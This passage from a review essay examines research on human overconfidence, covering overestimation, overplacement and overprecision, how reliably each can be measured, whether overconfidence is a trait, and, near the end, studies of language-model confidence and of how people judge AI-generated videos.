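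They added a second experiment, in which 74 students took a five-question practice quiz and then stated their chance of finishing in the top half on the full quiz. To encourage honesty, they had a computer draw a random percentage. If it was lower than the student's stated chance, she won $10 if she finished in the top half. Otherwise she entered a lottery in which her chance of winning was the drawn percentage. A student who overstated her chances therefore risked missing a lottery with better odds than her own.

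On average, students gave themselves a 67% chance of finishing in the top half, when the average should have been about 50%. Students who got all five practice questions right gave themselves a 71% chance, and 71% of them finished in the top half. Those who got three or four right gave themselves almost the same chance, about 69%, but only about 40% of them succeeded.

These students seem to have taken a good result on an easy practice quiz as evidence of their own ability, without allowing for how well everyone else did. Moore and Healy's theory describes this mistake, and in their model even a perfect Bayesian would make it if she didn't know the quiz was easy for everyone. Benoît and colleagues acknowledge this. Their tests assume that participants understand what kind of quiz they face, so a group that fails one of these tests may have misjudged the quiz without reasoning badly.

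They reply that participants in both experiments had learned how earlier test takers did. But by their own description, only half of the participants in the first experiment saw a chart of earlier scores. The chart made no difference to the bets. This is some evidence against the innocent explanation, because people who had misjudged only the difficulty should have become more cautious after seeing the chart.

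The quiz may also have been a poor measure of ability. If participants wrongly believed that it would reliably identify the best reasoners, too few of the confident ones would succeed even if they had judged their reasoning correctly. This is a serious possibility in the first experiment, where the cutoff for the top 30% was 19 out of 20. Only 18 of the 33 people with exactly that score could count as being in the top 30%, so one careless slip or a tie decided many of the bets.

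Whether these errors are irrational therefore depends on what people could have known. Moore and Healy's measure compares beliefs with facts, so it can record overplacement on an easy quiz even when everyone has reasoned well from limited information. Such errors should cancel out over a fair mixture of easy and hard quizzes. In the 2008 experiment, underplacement outweighed overplacement by an average of about 0.3 points across the three difficulties. Benoît and colleagues count that experiment as a proper test that found no general overplacement.

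### Betting on yourself

People may also bet on themselves because they enjoy it. Someone who thinks she has a 45% chance of finishing in the top half might still prefer that bet to a 50% lottery because she wants the result to depend on her. A researcher would mistake this preference for overconfidence.

Acting on that preference would also have cost little. Benoît and colleagues calculate that a student in their second experiment who overstated her chances by 30 percentage points lost less than 54 cents on average.

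Protte describes two attempts to measure the effect. In 2014, Owens, Grossman and Fackler let people bet either on themselves or on someone else. About 65% bet on themselves, and the researchers attributed 57% of the excess over half to a liking for control. In 2022, Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli had people choose between bets on their own performance in two tasks, so they bet on themselves either way. They concluded that control accounted for at least 68% of the apparent overconfidence when people chose between betting on themselves and betting on a lottery. A small excess remained, with 54% of people expecting to be in the top half.

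In 2011, Christoph Merkle and Martin Weber asked people for the probability that they belonged in each part of the distribution, instead of having them choose between bets. They rejected rational explanations in four of the six areas they studied and got mixed results in the other two. So both objections probably leave some overplacement unexplained, though less than a count of bets would suggest.

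The control objection barely weakens the 2008 results. Moore and Healy's participants earned as much for correctly forecasting a low score as for a high one, and they never had to choose between betting on themselves and on a lottery. A preference for control also can't explain why participants thought others had beaten them on the hard quizzes.

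## Are the three kinds separate, and can each be measured reliably?

Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision have different definitions, and a harder quiz raises overestimation while lowering overplacement. The same people could still be prone to all three. If a student is more overconfident than her classmates by all three measures, on both hard and easy quizzes and again next year, her overconfidence looks like a trait, a lasting tendency that differs between people. Psychologists disagree about whether overconfidence is a trait, largely because they disagree about how to measure it.

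### Consistency in the 2008 quizzes

In their 2008 experiment, Moore and Healy found a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of .95 for overprecision, but only .21 for overestimation and .29 for overplacement. Alpha is near 1 when repeated measurements rank people the same way. Moore and Healy found no significant link between the errors and their measures of personality, gender and ability.

Alpha rises with the number of measurements. If it covers all 18 quizzes, an alpha of .95 corresponds to an average correlation of about .51 between any two quizzes, and an alpha of .21 to a correlation of about .01. With a correlation that low, a person's overestimation on one quiz would barely predict her overestimation on another.

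Mixing easy and hard quizzes probably explains part of the low alpha. Participants with vague beliefs about their own scores overestimated more than others on hard quizzes and underestimated more on easy ones. Their errors had a stable cause but changed direction with difficulty, which would make alpha low even if each person's errors were quite predictable.

### Different tasks and different times

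Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, tested consistency on more varied tasks. They had 381 baseball fans predict the winners of ten games, solve ten visual puzzles from a standard reasoning test, and guess the weights of ten people in photographs to within 10 pounds. After each task, participants estimated their own score, the average score, and the percentage of participants who had received each score from 0 to 10. Ten months later, 138 of them repeated the whole procedure. In a separate study, 135 football fans predicted games twice, a week apart.

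| Error | Average correlation across tasks | Same, ten months later | Football, one week apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | .12 | .15 | .29 |
| Overplacement | .10 | .19 | .21 |
| Overprecision | .68 | .65 | .49 |

For comparison, scores on a narcissism questionnaire correlated at .73 over the ten months. Li and colleagues concluded that overestimation and overplacement are too inconsistent to count as traits, but that overprecision might be one.

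The measures exaggerate this contrast. To calculate overestimation, the researchers subtracted each person's actual score from their estimate, and scores on the baseball task were mostly luck. Participants averaged 5.02 out of 10, and their scores varied about as much as the number of heads in ten coin tosses. Nearly half the variance in overestimation therefore came from luck. Even if people's confidence had been perfectly stable, their overestimation on two such tasks would have correlated at only about .55. In the football study, people's estimates of their own scores correlated at .46 over the week, but their overestimation correlated at only .29.

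Luck can't explain all of the inconsistency, since .12 is far below .55. Even participants' raw estimates of their scores on the puzzles and the weights correlated at only .09.

That kind of luck did not affect the overprecision measure, which was the actual variance of everyone's scores minus the variance in the participant's reported percentages. The actual variance was the same for everyone, so the .68 reflects only how consistently people spread their percentages over the scale. The average reported variance was similar on every task, at 5.6 for baseball, 5.2 for the puzzles and 5.4 for the weights, although the actual variances were about 2.4, 4.6 and 2.4. The consistency could as easily come from a habit in filling in the form as from a stable degree of certainty.

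### Underprecision

Those figures also mean the participants were underprecise on all three tasks. Yet in the same article, Li and colleagues call overprecision the most pervasive of the three errors, found in almost every study that compares certainty with accuracy.

Their results don't refute this claim, because the question was about the spread of other people's scores. A teacher who is completely certain that her students' marks vary widely would still report a wide distribution. For the same reason, the correlation of .68 is weak evidence that excessive certainty is a trait. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the measure was unconventional.

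More conventional questions can also produce underprecision. In *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, Moore and Schatz (2020) asked 446 online workers to guess people's weights and say how likely each guess was to be within 10 pounds. The workers were overprecise: their average confidence was 66%, but only 36% of the guesses were that close. In a second experiment, 115 people gave ranges they thought had a 50% chance of containing the weight. These people were underprecise, because their ranges contained it 69% of the time.

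The same participants gave 50% ranges for the number on a ball drawn from a bingo cage of 100 numbered balls. Any range covering 50 numbers was correct. Their ranges contained the ball's number 66% of the time, so the ranges must have covered about two-thirds of the numbers. The task required no knowledge, so the mistake was probably in turning a percentage into a range.

Moore and Schatz cite an earlier finding that people make 50% ranges about as wide as 98% ranges. The same range can therefore look underprecise if researchers ask for 50% and overprecise if they ask for 98%. Much of the evidence that overprecision is nearly universal comes from 90% ranges, so it depends partly on the confidence level researchers chose. The 66% confidence in the first experiment does not have this problem, but confidence in single answers can't separate overprecision from overestimation.

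### Four questions about certainty

If people have a definite degree of certainty, different ways of asking about it should give similar results. Li and colleagues tested this with 242 people who tried to identify ten blurred images and then estimated their scores. Participants expressed their certainty about the estimate in four ways:

- a rating, from 1 to 7, of their confidence that it was within a point of their true score
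- a bet of up to $1 that it was within a point
- a range that they were 90% sure contained their true score
- a probability for every possible score

The answers correlated at only .11 on average. To estimate how strongly coherent people's answers would correlate, the researchers simulated agents who each drew all four answers from a single belief, and added as much random noise as there was variation in the real answers. The simulated answers correlated at .46. Academics at a conference had also predicted higher correlations than the experiment found. When 163 basketball fans answered similar questions about the winning margin in a championship game, the average correlation was .20.

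Li and colleagues conclude that most people have only a vague feeling of certainty and improvise an answer to each question. But their simulation sets a high standard, because its agents ranged from almost no certainty to almost complete certainty. The participants had all seen the same ten blurred images and may have been about equally unsure. If so, their answers would have correlated weakly even if each person was coherent. The simulated agents also bet either everything or nothing, while 146 of the 242 participants bet something in between, perhaps because they disliked risk.

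Even so, the low correlations weaken the claim that overprecision is the most stable of the three errors. The high figures, including the .95 from 2008, show that people answer one kind of question consistently, but someone who seems too sure on one kind may not seem too sure on another.

### Confidence without a reason

The blurred images came from *Individual differences in overconfidence* (Binnendyk and Pennycook, 2024). On an ordinary test, people who are doing well have good reason to be confident, so confidence partly reflects ability. Binnendyk and Pennycook wanted a task on which nobody had good reason to be confident. They showed each image for a fraction of a second and asked whether it was, for example, a chimpanzee or a baseball player. After ten images, they asked participants how far above chance they had scored.

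Participants in two samples averaged about 5.9 correct answers, slightly better than guessing, but their estimates did not rise with their scores (correlations of −.17 and −.02). The researchers argue that differences in the estimates therefore reflect a general tendency toward overconfidence. The task also predicted belief in conspiracy theories, a readiness to find randomly generated sentences profound, and claims to know about things that don't exist.

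However, confidence without a reason isn't always overconfidence. When Li and colleagues used the images and asked for a total score, participants got 6.53 right on average but estimated 4.39, less than the 5 they could expect from guessing. By the usual formula, they underestimated themselves. The task can rank people by confidence, but a high rank doesn't show that someone is overconfident, because some of the more confident participants may have been less wrong.

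In *Is Overconfidence a Trait?* (2024), Binnendyk, Pennycook, Li, Moore and others tried to settle the question through an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. They agreed on the tests and recorded their predictions before collecting data from 942 American adults. They used several new tasks on which success appeared to be random. People who were confident on one task tended to be confident on the others, both in the raw correlations and in a factor analysis, which estimates what several measures have in common. The researchers concluded that overconfidence "might be a trait".

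Li and colleagues later criticized this study for relying on one method, asking people for the probability that each answer was right. Someone who favors the high end of a percentage scale will do so on every task.

Researchers disagree much less about whether some people are generally more confident than others. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (2026) cites many studies in which confidence carried over from one cognitive test to another and was distinct from ability. The dispute is over what happens when researchers subtract accuracy from confidence. Binnendyk and Pennycook's approach avoids subtracting scores that are mostly luck. Li and colleagues reply that overconfidence is by definition confidence that exceeds accuracy, so researchers have to account for accuracy somehow.

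Men rated themselves higher relative to others than women did on all three of Li and colleagues' original tasks, but they also scored higher on the baseball predictions and the puzzles. Men overplaced themselves significantly more than women only on the weights task. A researcher who measured only confidence would have mistaken a real difference in performance for overconfidence.

### A common core

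Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Li and colleagues. They agree that single measures of overconfidence correlate only modestly, but argue that pooled measures reveal "core overconfidence", a stable trait. They find stable differences between people in all three errors, and a common core that persists over both short and long periods.

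Pooling scores across tasks can make a measure much more reliable. If overestimation on any two tasks correlates at .12, a total over three tasks has a reliability of about .29, over ten about .58, and over twenty about .73. Personality questionnaires likewise add up many questions that are each a poor measure. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measures, each based on a single estimate, were less reliable than such questionnaires. A tendency to overestimate can therefore be too weak to predict how much someone will overestimate on one quiz and still be measurable over many.

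A shared core could also appear without a general tendency to be overconfident. Low scorers tend to overestimate themselves because people's estimates vary less than their scores, so someone who is bad at geography, history, literature and science will tend to look overconfident in all four. To address this, Lawson and colleagues ran additional studies that minimized the correlation in accuracy between tasks, and the differences between people remained.

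The other problem is that errors calculated from the same quiz score can correlate because of luck. An unluckily low score raises both overestimation and overplacement, and it also raises overprecision if researchers measure overprecision as average confidence minus the share of correct answers. Binnendyk and Pennycook report that in a 2023 version of Lawson and colleagues' work, correlations between the three errors ranged from .22 to .59. Such correlations are stronger evidence of a common core when researchers measure each error with a different quiz, for example overestimation in geography and overplacement in literature.

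Core overconfidence may also have more than one cause. Lawson and colleagues found that it correlates with several traits, including narcissism and actively open-minded thinking (a willingness to consider evidence against one's own views). In general, each trait was linked either to confidence or to accuracy. Li and colleagues' puzzle results show a link through accuracy, since open-minded participants overestimated themselves less because they solved more puzzles, while their estimates were not significantly lower.

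### Why people are too sure

Moore and Healy's 2008 Bayesian theory did not explain overprecision. Moore (2022), in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems*, proposes that people are too sure because they neglect the ways they could be wrong. When there are many such ways, it is hard to think of them all. Someone guessing a stranger's weight may settle on 160 pounds without considering a heavy coat, an unusual build or her own poor record at guessing.

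The theory would explain why the form of the question matters so much. Giving a probability for every possible score makes a person consider the scores she thinks unlikely, whereas she can give a single range by concentrating on her best guess. Researchers have found that people's beliefs are better calibrated when they fill in a whole distribution. Li and colleagues also cite experiments from 1980 and 2017 in which making people consider alternatives reduced overprecision. These experiments are the best evidence for the theory, because changing what people thought about also changed how certain they were.

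Evidence from personality is weaker. If people are overprecise because they neglect contrary evidence, those who readily consider it should be less certain. In two of Li and colleagues' studies, more open-minded participants gave wider 90% confidence ranges, but the correlations were only about .2.

Moore's summary, that overprecision results from "being wrong and not knowing it", is close to a definition of the error. The theory needs an independent measure of which possibilities people have neglected. It also doesn't explain the bingo ranges, which were too wide even though every possible number was obvious.

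### Language models and AI-generated videos

Moore argues that neglect also explains overprecision in AI agents, and researchers have begun to apply all three categories to language models. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from 2024 on sets of ten multiple-choice science questions. Like people, the models tended to overestimate their scores on hard questions and underestimate them on easy ones, but their estimates changed even less with difficulty than people's do. Asking for the estimate without requiring answers reduced the overestimation. On expert-level chemistry, this cut the average gap between GPT-4o's confidence and its accuracy from about 31 percentage points to 16.

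Their test of overplacement is less convincing. They had each model answer the questions and estimate its score while playing an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person, and treated these roles as the "others". The models gave higher estimates as experts and lower ones as laymen, though their accuracy hardly changed.

Suppose a model predicts that it will get 7 questions right and gets 6. Then, playing an expert, it predicts 9 and again gets 6. Xu and colleagues subtract the model's error as itself from its error in the role, so they record 3 − 1 = 2 points of overplacement. Moore and Healy subtract in the other order, which gives −2, or underplacement. Neither figure compares the model with an expert, because no expert took the quiz. If real experts averaged 9, and the model had predicted that, Moore and Healy's formula would give (7 − 9) − (6 − 9) = 1, which is overplacement. The experiment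 shows that playing a role changes a model's stated confidence. To measure overplacement, researchers would have to ask the model how other people or models did and compare its answers with their actual scores.

Moore has designed two studies comparing people with language models. *Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (2026) measures overprecision by testing whether a reported distribution is narrower than the true one. In *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*, people and models guess how others answered survey questions and then estimate their own and others' performance, which allows a proper test of placement. The Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers invite forecasts of their results, lists both studies but gives no results.

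Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) used the categories in *Sure Enough to Share?* to study how people judge AI-generated videos. They showed 973 American adults 18 silent videos each, half of them AI-generated. Participants expected to classify 61.9% correctly and got 62.5% right, with an average confidence of 63.7% in their individual judgments. But they placed themselves 12.8 percentile points too high. Some of this gap may come from a difference in comparison groups, because participants estimated their rank among American adults and the researchers compared it with their rank among the participants.

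The near-perfect averages also hid large errors. The lowest-scoring quarter expected to get 59% right but got 45%, while the highest-scoring quarter expected 64% and got 82%. Regressive estimates would produce this pattern.

When Xue and colleagues included all three errors in one analysis, only overprecision was consistently linked to willingness to share the videos. They concede that their measure of overprecision, average confidence minus accuracy, can't cleanly separate it from overestimation. Their overestimation score subtracts the same accuracy, so the two scores differ only when participants' confidence while watching differed from how well they had expected to do. The link with sharing may therefore come from confidence alone, whether or not it was excessive.
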